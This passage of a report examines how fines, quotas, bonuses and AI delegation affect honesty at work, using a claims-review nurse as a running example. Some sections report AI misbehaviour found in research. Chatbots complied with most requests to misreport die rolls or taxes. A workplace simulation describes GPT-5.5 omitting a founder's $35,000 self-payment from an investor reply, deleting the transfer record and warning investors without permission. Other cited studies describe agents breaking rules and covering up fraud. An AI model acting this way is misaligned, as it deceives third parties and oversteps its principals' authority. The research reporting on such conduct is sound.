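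Köbis and colleagues (2019) tried to explain the conflict in a meta-analysis, *Intuitive Honesty Versus Dishonesty*. They combined experiments that pushed people to act on intuition, through time pressure or other means. These manipulations increased lying when the victim was abstract, such as the experimenters' budget, but had no significant effect when the lie would hurt a particular person. Far fewer of the experiments involved a particular victim, so the contrast is suggestive at best.

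These games also gave people seconds to answer, which tests their first impulse. The nurse has all day to think about what she is doing, but her quota means that each minute she spends on one task leaves less time for the others. None of this research gives good reason to think that a busy reviewer becomes less honest in general.

The distinction between abstract and particular victims may still matter to the pathologist. The patient in file 17 is little more than a number in a queue until she opens the record and reads in the physiotherapist's note that he fell on the stairs last week. If she is too rushed to read it, she may never learn enough about him for her concern to have any effect.

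## Day-care fines in Haifa and how incentives change moral motives

An employer's incentives may also change m, the weight the nurse gives to harm to patients. The best-known evidence that incentives can crowd out moral motives comes from parents in Haifa, Israel, who picked up their children late from day care.

Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, counted late pick-ups at ten private day-care centres over 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four in the afternoon. If a parent was late, a teacher had to wait with the child for no extra pay, and the contract did not specify any consequence for the parent. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres put up a notice announcing a fine of 10 shekels, about $2.70, for each child collected ten minutes late or more. The fine went to the owner along with the monthly fee of 1,400 shekels. At the start of week 17, a second notice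 cancelled the fine without explanation.

| Late pick-ups per centre per week | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | With the fine (weeks 5–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness rose at all six centres over the first few weeks of the fine, and it did not fall back when the fine ended.

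Most parents still came on time. A typical centre with the fine had about 34 children, or 170 pick-ups in a five-day week, so late pick-ups rose from roughly 5% to 11%. Two families who began coming late every day would account for nearly all of that increase. The published counts are for whole centres, so they can't show whether many parents came late slightly more often or a few came late much more often. The study covered only ten centres and tested one size of fine, yet other researchers have cited it more than 2,000 times, as Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues point out in *Is a Fine Still a Price*.

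### Why lateness rose

The study's title, "A Fine Is a Price", refers to its most famous explanation. Before the fine, parents may have thought the waiting teacher was doing them a favour they should not exploit. The fine put a price on the favour, and people who pay for a service need not feel guilty about using it. The price was also ordinary, since 10 shekels would have bought 30 to 40 minutes of babysitting. Gneezy and Rustichini had to add another social rule, "Once a commodity, always a commodity", to explain why lateness stayed high after the fine ended.

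They also offered an explanation that doesn't require anyone's moral motives to change. The contract specified no penalty for lateness, so a parent who was often late might have feared that the manager would eventually expel the child. Suppose some managers would do that, others would never go beyond a small fine, and parents can't tell which kind they have. Parents then keep their lateness low enough to avoid risking expulsion. Once the manager announces a 10-shekel fine, they conclude that she is lenient and won't go further, so they come late whenever the convenience is worth more than 10 shekels. They still believe she is lenient after the fine is cancelled, so their fear of expulsion doesn't return.

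Some parents' lateness may also have encouraged others to be late, because a teacher who is already waiting for one child loses little by waiting for a second. Gneezy and Rustichini concluded that their data could not rule out either of the two main explanations. The study is therefore good evidence that a small fine can increase the behavior it penalizes, but much weaker evidence of crowding out.

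The difference matters to an employer. In the nurse's original example, mH and F are both 200 minutes, o is zero and p is 0.05, so checking is worth 20 minutes to her and takes 15. Part of F is a vague fear that she could lose her licence over a wrongful denial. The insurer now announces that each wrongful denial will cost her half an hour's pay. If she takes this to be the whole penalty, F drops to 30, checking is worth 0.05 × 230 = 11.5 minutes, and she stops. If she instead comes to see wrongful denials as something she pays for, mH might fall to 50. Even if F stays at 200, checking is then worth only 12.5 minutes, and she also stops. The insurer could fix the first problem by making clear that serious consequences remain possible, but that would do little for a nurse who no longer feels she owes the patient anything.

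Fines for late parents have worked elsewhere. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, studied the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine, which introduced them at its 32 after-school centres in January 2013. Late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month to 96. The earlier figure is estimated from the 11 centres with full records, but the January to May count at those 11 also fell, from 271 to 157. Every centre had the fine, so there was no comparison group.

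The town charged between €1 and €10 per quarter-hour, depending on the family's income, and reserved the right to exclude children whose parents were repeatedly late. It had spent a year designing the scheme with a working group that included parents. It justified the fine by pointing to the trouble lateness caused staff, many of whom had children of their own. Deschamps and Pénin credit all these features, but the town introduced them together, so nobody can tell which ones mattered. The threat of exclusion meant parents could not assume a fine was the worst penalty. The appeal on behalf of the staff may have kept parents from seeing lateness as something they were entitled to buy.

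### Paying for files when nobody can measure care

An incentive can harm patients without changing anyone's motives or beliefs. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker who divides her effort between several tasks when her employer can measure only some of them. Suppose the nurse divides her day between reading files and closing them, which means signing the decision and sending it on. The insurer can count closed files but can't measure how carefully she read them.

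In the model, a minute of either task tires her equally, and she is content to work a normal day without a bonus. On a fixed salary she has no reason to prefer one task to the other, so she divides her time as the insurer asks. If reading a file takes 15 minutes and closing it takes one, she handles 30 files in eight hours.

Now the insurer adds a one-dollar bonus for every closed file. Closing a file takes her a minute, and she earns nothing extra for reading it, so she moves all her time to closing. With a long enough queue, she would sign 480 files a day without reading any of them. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that when work is worthless without the part nobody can measure, the employer's best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus.

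A nurse with some moral motivation would not go that far. She would keep reading as long as another minute of reading mattered more to her than a dollar. But the bonus still raises c in her inequality, because reading file 17 now costs her the $15 she could have earned by closing other files.

In a more general version of the model, the two tasks compete only partly, and the worker does some of both. Paying for volume then makes sense only if

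B₁ > kB₂

where B₁ is what the employer gains from an extra minute of closing files, B₂ is what it gains from an extra minute of reading, and k is the number of minutes of reading lost for each minute added to closing. Suppose B₁ is $1 and k is 0.5. If the insurer counts only the appeals it would lose, an extra minute of reading might be worth 50 cents to it. Since 0.5 × 0.50 is 25 cents, which is less than $1, it should pay per file. If it also counted the patients' losses, the minute might be worth $3. Then kB₂ is $1.50 and it should not. These figures are invented, but they show a limit of the theory as a guide to protecting patients. The best contract is best for the employer, and the patient's interests count only as far as the employer shares them or bears the cost of ignoring them.

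The obvious remedy is to measure quality as well. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that manufacturers who pay by the piece often inspect the work closely. An insurer could have a second nurse re-read a random sample of closed files. Another remedy is to give the tasks to different people, paying bonuses to those whose work is easy to count and salaries to the rest. This is difficult when reading the file and signing it are parts of the same decision. Patients' length of stay in nursing homes and workers' use of AI are also easy to count, and companies have set targets for both.

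Workers can also inflate a performance measure without improving their work. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 giving students the answers to a state test to improve her own performance rating. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004) asked people to make words out of sets of letters and report their own results. Some people had a specific goal and others were told to do their best. People who missed a goal were more likely to overstate their results than people told to do their best, whether or not the goal carried a cash reward. The effect was strongest among those who had only just fallen short.

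A nurse two files short of her quota at five o'clock is in much the same position if the only proof of review is a box she ticks herself. The experiment applies to work like hers, where people report their own output and are unlikely to be checked, and applies less to quotas that a computer counts. It also doesn't show that goals make people dishonest in general, since a person who comfortably meets a target has no reason to lie about it.

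### What people infer from a reward

In the multitask model, the nurse takes a bonus at face value. People also ask themselves why someone is offering one. Bénabou and Tirole (2003), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, modelled a manager who knows more about a task than the worker does. The worker makes the effort if

θ(V + b) ≥ ĉ

where θ is the chance of success, V is what success is worth to her, b is the bonus for success and ĉ is her best guess at how burdensome the task will be. A larger bonus raises the left side. But managers have more need of bonuses when a task is unpleasant, so the offer also raises ĉ.

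Suppose a caseworker is certain to succeed at a task, values success at 10, and estimates the burden of the effort at 8. She would do the task without a bonus. When her manager offers a bonus of 3, she concludes that the task must be worse than she thought and raises her estimate to 12. She still does it, because success and the bonus are together worth 13. If the bonus later ends and her estimate is still 12, she stops, because success alone is worth only 10. In the model's equilibrium, a bonus always increases effort while it lasts and can reduce it afterwards.

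That could help explain why parents in Haifa did not go back to their old habits, but not why lateness rose while the fine was in force. The theory also applies only if the manager knows something the worker doesn't. An experienced nurse knows how tedious her files are and would learn little from a bonus, but she may know much less about a newly installed AI tool. If the insurer offered a reward for catching the tool's mistakes, she might reasonably infer that it makes a lot of them. Her estimate of p would rise and she would check more.

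Bénabou and Tirole warn that a simple comparison of offices can make bonuses look harmful when they are helping, because managers offer the strongest incentives where people are least willing to do the work.

A reward can also affect what a good deed says about the person who does it. In Bénabou and Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, a person chooses how much of a good deed to do, written a, to make the following as large as possible:

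(vₐ + v_y·y)a − C(a) + μₐE(vₐ) − μ_yE(v_y)

The person's concern for the cause is vₐ, and their concern for money is v_y. The reward per unit is y, and C(a) is the cost of the effort. E(vₐ) and E(v_y) are other people's estimates of the person's generosity and greed, given the deed and the reward, and the two μs measure how much the person cares about those estimates.

A nurse who stays late without pay to go through a difficult file shows her colleagues that she cares about patients. If the insurer then pays $20 for each file reviewed after hours, a nurse who only wants the money will stay late too, and the colleagues can no longer tell the two apart. The $20 makes staying late more attractive through the term v_y·y, but staying late now earns the first nurse less admiration and may even look greedy, so she goes home if she values the lost admiration at more than $20.

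This kind of crowding out happens only if other people see the deed or the nurse judges her own character by it. It is most likely when the reward is small. In another experiment that Gneezy and Rustichini describe, people paid a tenth of a shekel for each correct answer on an IQ test did worse than people paid nothing per answer, and worse than those paid one or three shekels.

Concern for their own image can also lead people to avoid information. Bénabou and Tirole cite an experiment by Dana, Kuang and Weber in which people could choose not to find out how their decisions affected someone else. Many who would otherwise have been generous chose not to know and then acted selfishly. A nurse who suspects that the physiotherapist's note will require her to overturn the denial may have the same reason not to open it, and in a computer log this would look exactly like inattention.

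### Where rewards help

Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford (2014) combined 40 years of research, covering more than 200,000 people, in *Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance*. People who were more interested in a task performed it better, whether or not they also had an incentive. This link was weaker, but did not disappear, when the incentive depended directly on performance, as crowding out would predict. Interest predicted the quality of people's work better than incentives did, while incentives better predicted the quantity.

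That last result fits the multitask model, although it comes from correlations across many studies. It also concerns interest in the task itself. A nurse can find claims files boring and still refuse to sign a wrongful denial, so the meta-analysis is only indirect evidence about moral motivation.

Donating blood is closer to a moral act than picking up a child on time. Richard Titmuss argued in 1970 that paying donors could reduce the supply of blood, and Deschamps and Pénin describe early research in which moderate payments reduced the amount of blood students offered, while larger payments raised it again. In *Crowding Out in Blood Donation* (2008), Mellström and Johannesson offered Swedish students a small payment to take the health examination required of new donors. The offer cut the share of women who agreed by almost half but had no significant effect on men. When students could give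 the money to charity instead, the effect on women disappeared.

Results from actual blood drives are more favourable to rewards. Lacetera, Macis and Slonim (2012), in *Will There Be Blood?*, analysed nearly 14,000 American Red Cross drives and ran a field experiment. Gifts attracted more donors, especially when the gifts were more valuable, and did not raise the share of people ineligible to give. However, a substantial part of the increase came from donors who would otherwise have gone to a neighbouring drive with no gift.

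Blood banks screen donors and test their blood, so a donor can't earn a gift card with a fake donation. A signed denial, however, looks the same whether or not the nurse read the file. The blood drives are good evidence that a reward need not destroy a decent motive, but they don't show that it is safe to pay for reviews that nobody inspects.

### Working under an automated judge

Employers increasingly use software to set targets for staff and score their work. *The Challenges of Algorithm-Based HR Decision-Making for Personal Integrity* (Leicht-Deobald, Busch and colleagues, 2019) argues that this could crowd out integrity in favour of mere compliance, because people come to trust the procedure and stop asking what a situation requires. The paper is theoretical, and later experiments give its argument mixed support.

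In *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*, Abel, Dawi and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,491 people who had agreed to do unpaid work for a good cause. The volunteers wrote messages asking for donations to a food bank. Some expected other people to rate their message, and others expected an AI to. Within each group, some could earn up to a dollar depending on the rating, plus $10 if their message was among the best 20.

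The pay did not crowd out effort. Among volunteers with human raters, it added 42 seconds to an average writing time of just under five minutes. It did not reduce the time they spent on an optional extra task or the amount they gave to the food bank. These incentives rewarded good messages, so the volunteers, unlike a nurse with a quota, never had to choose between the money and the cause.

Being rated by an AI reduced effort only among volunteers who cared less about the cause. They wrote for 36 to 40 seconds less than similar volunteers with human raters, and the pay did not make up the difference. Those who cared more wrote for as long whether a human or an AI rated them. Telling volunteers that the AI would use human criteria, such as how sympathetic a message was, had no effect.

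The main reason the researchers could identify for the drop in writing time was doubt that the AI would recognise a good message, but this explained only about a quarter of the drop. A person who expects careful work to go unrecognised has less reason to do it, even if their values haven't changed. The drop also had little practical effect, because time spent writing was only weakly related to message quality.

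Dorner and Fellner-Röhling (2025), in *Performance consequences of automated workplace control*, studied control instead of evaluation. They paired 244 workers with 244 bosses who profited from their work. The workers moved sliders on a screen to an exact midpoint, and in some rounds they earned nothing unless they placed a minimum number correctly. Either the boss or an algorithm acting on the boss's behalf decided whether to impose this minimum.

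Workers placed more sliders in rounds where a human boss had imposed the minimum than in rounds where the boss had not, although the researchers had expected control to reduce performance. Control by the algorithm made no difference. The difference between the effects of human and algorithmic control was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.058). The comparison for human bosses is also less reliable, because they chose when to impose control, whereas the algorithm did so at random.

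Workers who had been under control were, however, less likely to entrust any money to their boss in a final game, whether the boss or the algorithm had imposed the control. The slider task also had no unmonitored part for workers to neglect, because the number of sliders was the whole job. Dorner and Fellner-Röhling cite earlier experiments in which monitored workers did worse on the parts of a job that nobody was watching. They also cite a study in which the most intrinsically motivated workers reacted worst to monitoring, the opposite of the pattern among Abel's volunteers. Being rated by a machine may feel different from being watched by an employer, because someone who works for a cause can disregard a poor judge but may take surveillance as a sign of distrust.

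The most important effects may be outside the main task. TUM School of Management's *The Social Cost of Algorithmic Management* (2024) describes an experiment in which about 1,000 online workers wrote advertising slogans for a German van-rental company, with either a person or an algorithm guiding and evaluating them. The two groups' slogans were about equally good. But when the researchers asked the workers for advice to pass on to others, those under the algorithm gave about 20% less advice, and its quality was lower.

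In a follow-up based on written scenarios, people were less willing to help when the algorithm evaluated their performance, but not when it only planned their schedules. The effect persisted when a human manager used the algorithm. In a separate survey of transport and logistics workers, the effect was weaker among those who regularly spent time with colleagues, although people who like helping may also be more sociable. In a claims office, colleagues might stop giving each other two-minute opinions on odd files, and a count of closed files would not reveal the loss.

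## Experiments on handing a dishonest task to a machine

A manager who sets an insurer's software to favour savings over accuracy may cause a man who falls on the stairs to be refused care, without ever writing an instruction to refuse it. Researchers have begun to test whether people ask machines to do things they wouldn't do themselves, and whether machines are more likely than people to comply.

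*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) describes 13 experiments with online participants. In the first two, people watched ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for every point they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so honest reporting earned 35 cents and reporting ten sixes earned 60.

Some participants reported their die rolls themselves, while others had a simple program report for them. One group wrote explicit rules for what the program should report for each of the six possible rolls, so anyone who cheated had to write the equivalent of "if the die shows 1, report 6". A second group chose one of three sets of examples to train the program on: one with accurate reports, one with some inflated reports, and one in which every report was a six. A third group set the program's goal by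 turning a dial with seven settings, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

In the first experiment, people had to use the method the researchers gave them. In the second, people given a program could choose to report for themselves instead, and about half did, regardless of which method they were offered. The table excludes those people.

| How people reported | Participants (first, second experiment) | Honest in each experiment |
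|---|---|---|
| By themselves | 152, 205 | 95% |
| Explicit rules | 142, 104 | about 75% |
| Choice of training data | 150, 103 | about 50% |
| Goal on a dial | 153, 99 | about 15% |

The last row overstates how dishonest people were. Only one of the seven dial settings counted as honest, so if people had chosen settings at random, 14% would have counted as honest. Someone who set the dial one notch from full accuracy counted as dishonest, even though they claimed only about four cents too much. The main results still held when the researchers compared the amounts people claimed, so the dial did raise dishonesty.

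### What a vague instruction hides

Köbis and colleagues think most people hold back from cheating because they don't want to see themselves as cheats. Someone who turns a dial towards profit doesn't have to spell out the lie, as she would if she wrote a false rule. She can tell herself that she only asked for a good result and the program chose how to get it. Agne Kajackaite, a behavioural economist outside the team, gave much the same explanation in Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI*. The article also quotes a participant in a later experiment who asked an AI to do what it thought right, then added, "But if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad."

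Vagueness can't be the whole explanation, though, because about 25% of people cheated when they gave the machine explicit rules, compared with 5% of those who reported for themselves. The researchers had not expected that gap. Perhaps people find it easier to set up a lie once, in advance, than to tell it up to ten times while looking at the die.

People also seem willing to cheat through a machine when they know what it will do. Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues gave 788 people the same dial in *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation*. Half of them could see a table of what the program would report at each setting and how much it would earn them. These people tried 7.5 settings on average, compared with 2.8 among those without the table, and predicted their earnings more accurately, but they cheated just as much.

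The researchers also relabeled the dial for half the participants, so that it ran from "maximize honesty" to "maximize cheating" but worked the same way. The share who chose the fully honest setting rose from 11% to 30%, and the share who chose the most profitable one fell from 31% to 20%. An honest setting paid 35 pence. Participants earned 51 pence on average with the original labels and 46 with the new ones, so the new labels reduced the dishonest gain by about a third. Two of the researchers had also worked on the original study, so this is a useful extension but not an independent replication.

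A manager choosing software may not even need to set the dial. In a further experiment by Köbis and colleagues, people picked an agent after seeing its past die-roll reports, and they preferred dishonest agents. They chose fully dishonest machines more often than fully dishonest humans. An insurer that buys whichever claims tool has saved other insurers the most money could get a harsh one in the same way, with no record that anyone had asked for it. Zoe Rahwan, one of the researchers, says in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?* that nobody can tell from a log containing the instruction "maximize my profit" whether the user meant it innocently.

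An experiment in which selfish choices left a real person with less money supports the same conclusion, but less firmly. The NYU Engelberg Center describes a study in which people split $10 with a stranger and could involve ChatGPT in the decision, which made the experiment take much longer. About 35% involved it, and they gave the stranger significantly less than the other participants did. People who already meant to give less may have been more likely to involve ChatGPT, so the difference doesn't prove that the AI made anyone meaner. It does suggest that some people will spend extra time to distance themselves from an unkind decision by involving a machine, which would be odd if people delegated only for efficiency.

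### Excusing the act or failing to see it

Psychologists have two well-known accounts of how decent people come to act dishonestly. In Albert Bandura's theory of *moral disengagement*, people keep their standards but avoid the self-reproach that normally enforces them by giving the act a milder name, passing responsibility to someone else or playing down the harm. Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick proposed *ethical fading*, in which people stop noticing the moral side of a decision. They see only a business or technical problem, so they feel no need to excuse what they do.

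A nurse who had morally disengaged might admit that the denial would hurt the patient but say that the software made the decision. Some staff at the care-management company naviHealth similarly described themselves as messengers. A nurse who had stopped noticing the moral question would see only a file to close.

The results in Engelmann and colleagues' table fit poorly with one part of Bandura's theory. If people cheat because a machine hides the link between their choice and its result, showing them the link should restrain them, and it didn't. The label results don't help decide between Bandura's theory and ethical fading, since both predict that milder words make wrongdoing easier. The exit questionnaire is more helpful. People with the "profit" label cheated more than people with the "cheating" label, yet they rated their own conduct as more honest and high settings as more permissible,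 as ethical fading predicts.

But fading can't account for the 20% who set the dial to "maximize cheating". Another participant, who wanted "to maximise the bonus without straying too far from accuracy", seems to have seen the conflict. Reported guilt doesn't settle whether participants saw the conflict, because it was low in every group, and Köbis and colleagues found no clear pattern in their own measures of moral emotion.

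A more mundane explanation needs neither theory. Participants could reasonably have taken a setting marked "maximize profit" as permission to use it, because the researchers who were paying them had built the dial. They could infer from the label "maximize cheating" that the researchers disapproved of that setting. On this reading, the labels changed people's beliefs about the rules without affecting their consciences.

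The advice for employers is similar in all three cases, because staff also learn what is acceptable from the screens their employer gives them. Changing the nurse's button from "Accept recommendation" to "Refuse this patient home care" would cost almost nothing and might do some good. The effect might also wear off, because the participants set one dial once, whereas the nurse would press the button up to 30 times a day.

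### Who refuses

People use nothing close to a dial or training data when they give orders to each other. To compare machines with people directly, Köbis and colleagues asked 390 participants to write instructions in ordinary language, one set for a human and one for a chatbot. By their own account, participants asked for some cheating in about 25% of these instructions, roughly the same rate as with explicit rules. They did not request significantly more cheating from the chatbot than from the human.

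The larger difference was in how the agents responded to the instructions. The human agents were 975 people, who could earn five cents for each report that matched what the writer wanted. Only two of the ten rolls were sixes, so a person who answered a request for ten sixes honestly would earn 10 cents instead of 50. Each person handled four sets of instructions but was paid for only one, so refusing one such request lowered their expected pay by about 10 cents. About half refused. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of such requests, and Llama 3.3 with 79%.

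In a second version of the experiment, people earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. Here, participants did ask for slightly more dishonesty from machines than from human agents. On average, they intended machines to declare 83% of the income and human agents to declare 85%. The machines complied with dishonest requests less than they had in the die task, perhaps because tax evasion is a more familiar kind of wrongdoing. Across the two tasks, human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the requests for complete dishonesty, and machines carried out roughly 60% to 95%.

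If a company's managers issued 100 thoroughly dishonest instructions a year, then at these rates human clerks would carry out between 25 and 40 of them, and software between 60 and 95. The company could do far more harm after automating the work even if its managers were no worse than before. But the figure for clerks is probably too low for a real office, because the human agents risked only a few cents by refusing and would never meet the person giving the orders, while an employee may have a mortgage to pay and a supervisor to answer to.

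The researchers then tried to make the models refuse. They wrote a general reminder about fairness and integrity, a reminder that misreporting the die is dishonest, and a flat prohibition on misreporting. They tested each one in two places, the hidden instructions that a developer writes and the end of the user's request. The prohibition at the end of the request worked best. GPT-4, the oldest model, mostly refused under all six arrangements, but in the die-roll task the other three mostly complied unless the prohibition came at the end of the request.

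A user who wants to cheat won't add a sentence forbidding it. An employer could have its software add one automatically, as the researchers did, but somebody would have to foresee each kind of misconduct and want to prevent it. "Do not misreport the die" is easy to write, but to forbid wrongful denials, an insurer would have to define which denials are wrongful, even though it saves money on some of them.

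Köbis and colleagues also recommend leaving people free not to delegate. After trying the task themselves and handing it to both kinds of agent, 74% of participants said they would rather do it themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated. An employer who requires staff to use a tool takes that choice away.

### Newer models

The safeguard tests date from January 2025, and AI companies have since replaced all four models. The closest evidence on their successors comes from a different kind of test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) put recent models into simulated workplaces and looked for misconduct. In one simulation, GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of Marcus, a fictional founder who was closing his company and had moved $35,000 of its money to himself.

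Marcus made a series of requests to the model without ever asking it to help with a fraud. He first asked it to send 11 investors a notice of their final payout, and it did. The model then read a note from a lawyer telling Marcus not to send any such notice until she had approved the figure. When an investor questioned the amount, Marcus asked for a short, friendly reply, and the model wrote one that left out the $35,000 transfer. He said the record of the transfer was outdated, and the model deleted the record. It refused only when he asked it to rewrite board minutes to imply that the board had approved the payment.

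So the model stopped at the request that least resembled ordinary office work. In another run it recognised the problem at the start and refused to send the notice. In a third it helped at first, then warned the investors without Marcus's permission. These runs show that the model can help a good deal before refusing to forge a document, but not how often it would help a real person in Marcus's position, because Lynch and colleagues deliberately searched for scenarios that would produce failures.

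Models can also break rules to save money without hiding it. In the simulated purchasing decisions of *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), AI agents weighed a requirement to use certified suppliers against the savings from ignoring it. They justified their violations openly, so an auditor who read their explanations could catch the violations. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) reports more worrying behavior, in which AI agents covered up fraud and violent crime when a company's interests conflicted with the law.

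### From online workers to professionals

The participants in the die-roll experiments could gain at most 25 cents by cheating and owed nobody a professional duty. Köbis and colleagues point out that behaviour in die-roll games predicts fare-dodging and deceptive sales practices, so the results still have some relevance despite the small stakes. But a nurse who signs a wrongful denial is avoiding trouble rather than making money, and she harms someone whose name is on the file.

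One experiment found that experienced managers bent figures less when their assistant was software rather than a person, the opposite of what the headline result might suggest. In *The Attenuating Effect of Intelligent Agents and Agent Autonomy on Managers’ Ability*, 146 managers imagined running a division and estimated its future expenses, such as warranty claims and unpaid bills. The assistant would gather evidence to support the estimate. Managers felt more in control of the software assistant and so found it harder to share the blame with it.

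The results are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Köbis and colleagues found that people cheated more through a program than when acting alone. The managers always had an assistant, and that study compared how much cover a human and a software assistant gave them. A company that replaces a junior accountant with software might therefore see more careful estimates from the manager above, but it would also lose an employee who might have refused to support a false one. The managers also distorted the figures more when their assistant, human or software, could depart from instructions unpredictably. Today's AI agents have far more freedom than a program that follows fixed steps, so the advantage of software may shrink.

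Giving software a human role may also weaken the sense of responsibility. HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* describes an experiment in which managers checked work for errors. For most of them, it made little difference whether the researchers described the AI as an employee or a tool. But among the roughly 23% whose organisations already listed AI agents on their staff charts, managers caught about 16% fewer errors when the AI was described as an employee. Because this effect appeared in only one subgroup, it needs to be replicated before organisations change their staff charts in response.

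A professional's sense of identity could also make her more or less honest. Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014), in *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, had bank employees toss a coin in private and report the results, some of which earned them money. Before tossing, some employees answered questions that reminded them of their job. According to Discover magazine, this group reported winning 58.2% of their tosses and the others 51.6%, when chance would give 50%. If the coins were fair, the reminded bankers misreported about one losing toss in six as a win. Cohn and colleagues found no such effect among students or employees in other industries, and blamed the culture of banking.

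Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019), in *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, repeated the game with other bankers and did not find the effect. Inverse reports that they tested 148 employees of a bank in the Middle East and 620 of a bank in Asia, so a small sample is an unlikely explanation, at least for the Asian bank. Selection is a better explanation, because the researchers approached 27 financial institutions, 14 of them investment banks, and only two commercial banks agreed to take part, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation*. The original team replied that banks with a history of misconduct were probably less likely to let their staff participate.

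The 2014 result may well have been true of the bankers it tested, but it can't support a general claim that bankers are dishonest at work, let alone professionals as a whole. It also gives no reason to expect that reminding people of their profession will make them more honest, because the reminder either made bankers less honest or had no clear effect. Reminding nurses of their profession might still help, since nursing has different norms from banking. But the nurse in the insurer's office is also an insurance employee, and a screen that counts her closed files mainly reminds her of that role.

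## A company that required 200 AI queries a month

Employers who have paid for an AI tool often want proof that staff use it, and a count of how often they do is the easiest proof to collect. In a survey by the freelancing platform Upwork, just over a third of top executives said they had begun to make some AI tools compulsory (Fortune, 2024).

Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) followed one such requirement query by query in *When Less Is More*. The company, given the pseudonym "MedTech Corp", makes medical devices and has branches across China. In March 2025 it gave about 5,000 non-production staff an assistant that could search its technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. With it, a salesperson could prepare for a hospital visit in about 10 minutes instead of 40 to 60. By the end of the month, only 14.8% of staff had tried it.

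The chief executive's office then ordered everyone to send at least 200 queries a month. The penalty was a formal warning for a first failure and a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay, for repeated failures. By the end of June, three months into the requirement, only 59% had ever sent a query, so the threat of a fine evidently did not persuade everyone to use the assistant.

### How employees reached the target

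Among employees who used the assistant in a given month, 12% stopped at exactly 200 queries and only 5% went above 220. People who used it only when it helped would have had no reason to stop at the same round number. Many also put off their queries until the end of the month. Each workday in the first half of the month accounted for about 3% of the month's queries, while each of the last few workdays accounted for 7% to 8%.

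Gong and colleagues had the text of every query and counted a query as repeated if it exactly matched an earlier one by the same employee in the same month. A language model then sorted the queries into clearly work-related, loosely work-related, and personal or off-task. The model received the employee's position and department but not the date or the target, so information about the target could not have influenced the labels. Off-task queries included a request for a groom's wedding speech and a question about whether an air fryer destroys the omega-3 in fish. Under the 200-query target, 31% of queries were repeated or off-task.

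Three people also labelled 1,000 randomly chosen queries, and the model agreed closely with the majority (Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.815 out of 1). But the labellers worked from the same text and job details as the model, so their agreement with it can't show whether an employee needed the answer.

The true share of padding could well be higher than 31%. The test for repetition missed queries in which an employee had changed one word, and a query counted as clearly work-related if it contained a single term from the employee's own field. In one sample query, an employee asked whether it is correct that "the basic requirements for medical-device products are safety and effectiveness", which few people at a medical-device company would need to ask. Some repeats may not have been padding, because people sometimes repeat a question in the hope of a better answer.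 However, the repeats clustered near the monthly deadline and became rarer when the target fell.

### Halving the target

After three months, branches complained that 200 queries took too much time. Headquarters cut the target to 100 in July 2025 without looking at what employees had been asking. It announced the change in a memo instead of a formal notice, and some branches treated the memo as a new rule while others waited for confirmation. Of the 42 branches in the main analysis, 19 switched in July and eight more by December. The other 15 were still enforcing the old target at the end of the year.

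This muddle made a causal estimate possible. A simple comparison of June with July would mix the effect of the new target with anything else that changed that summer. Gong and colleagues instead compared the change in branches that had switched with the change over the same months in branches still on 200. Suppose an employee in a switching branch goes from 110 queries a month to 75, while one in a branch that has not switched goes from 100 to 94. The falls are 35 and 6, so the estimated effect of the lower target is a fall of 29. Their regression makes this comparison for all the employees at once:

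queries = employee's usual level + month effect + β × switched + error

Here "switched" is 1 if the employee's branch has adopted the lower target and 0 if it hasn't, and β is the effect of adopting it. The employee's usual level accounts for lasting differences between people, and the month effect for anything that affected the whole company. We still have to assume that, without the new target, use in the two sets of branches would have moved in parallel.

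| Monthly outcome per employee | Effect of the lower target | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All queries | −28.7 | −42.9 to −16.9 |
| Repeated or off-task queries | −26.0 | −33.1 to −19.0 |
| Work-related queries, not repeated | −2.7 | −14.2 to 7.5 |
| Sales (sales staff only) | +7% | about 1% to 14% |

Total use fell by 30% of its average, and repeated or off-task queries accounted for about 90% of the drop. Queries with the top relevance score, such as a question about a particular product for a particular customer, rose by 11.5 a month. Most of the queries the company lost seem to have had no value to it.

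Work-related queries changed little on average because two groups of employees moved in opposite directions. Employees who had finished at least one month near 200 cut about 39 repeated or off-task queries and 20 work-related ones. Other employees cut 13 repeated or off-task queries and added 14 work-related ones. Whether the company lost anything useful depends on whether the 20 work-related queries were real questions or padding that mentioned a product, and the labels don't distinguish between the two.

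### Weak points in the estimate

Nobody assigned the branches at random. A branch that acted promptly on an informal memo may have had more attentive managers, who could also have been improving other things. The branches that switched had also used the assistant more beforehand, with 88 queries per employee a month compared with 67. That gap could be due to chance (p = 0.20), but with only 42 branches, a real difference could easily fail to reach statistical significance.

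The regression removes such differences if they are constant, but it could mislead if the branches were already diverging. Gong and colleagues found no sign that they were. But for the 19 branches that switched in July, the researchers had only four earlier months to examine, and the mandate was in force for only three of those months.

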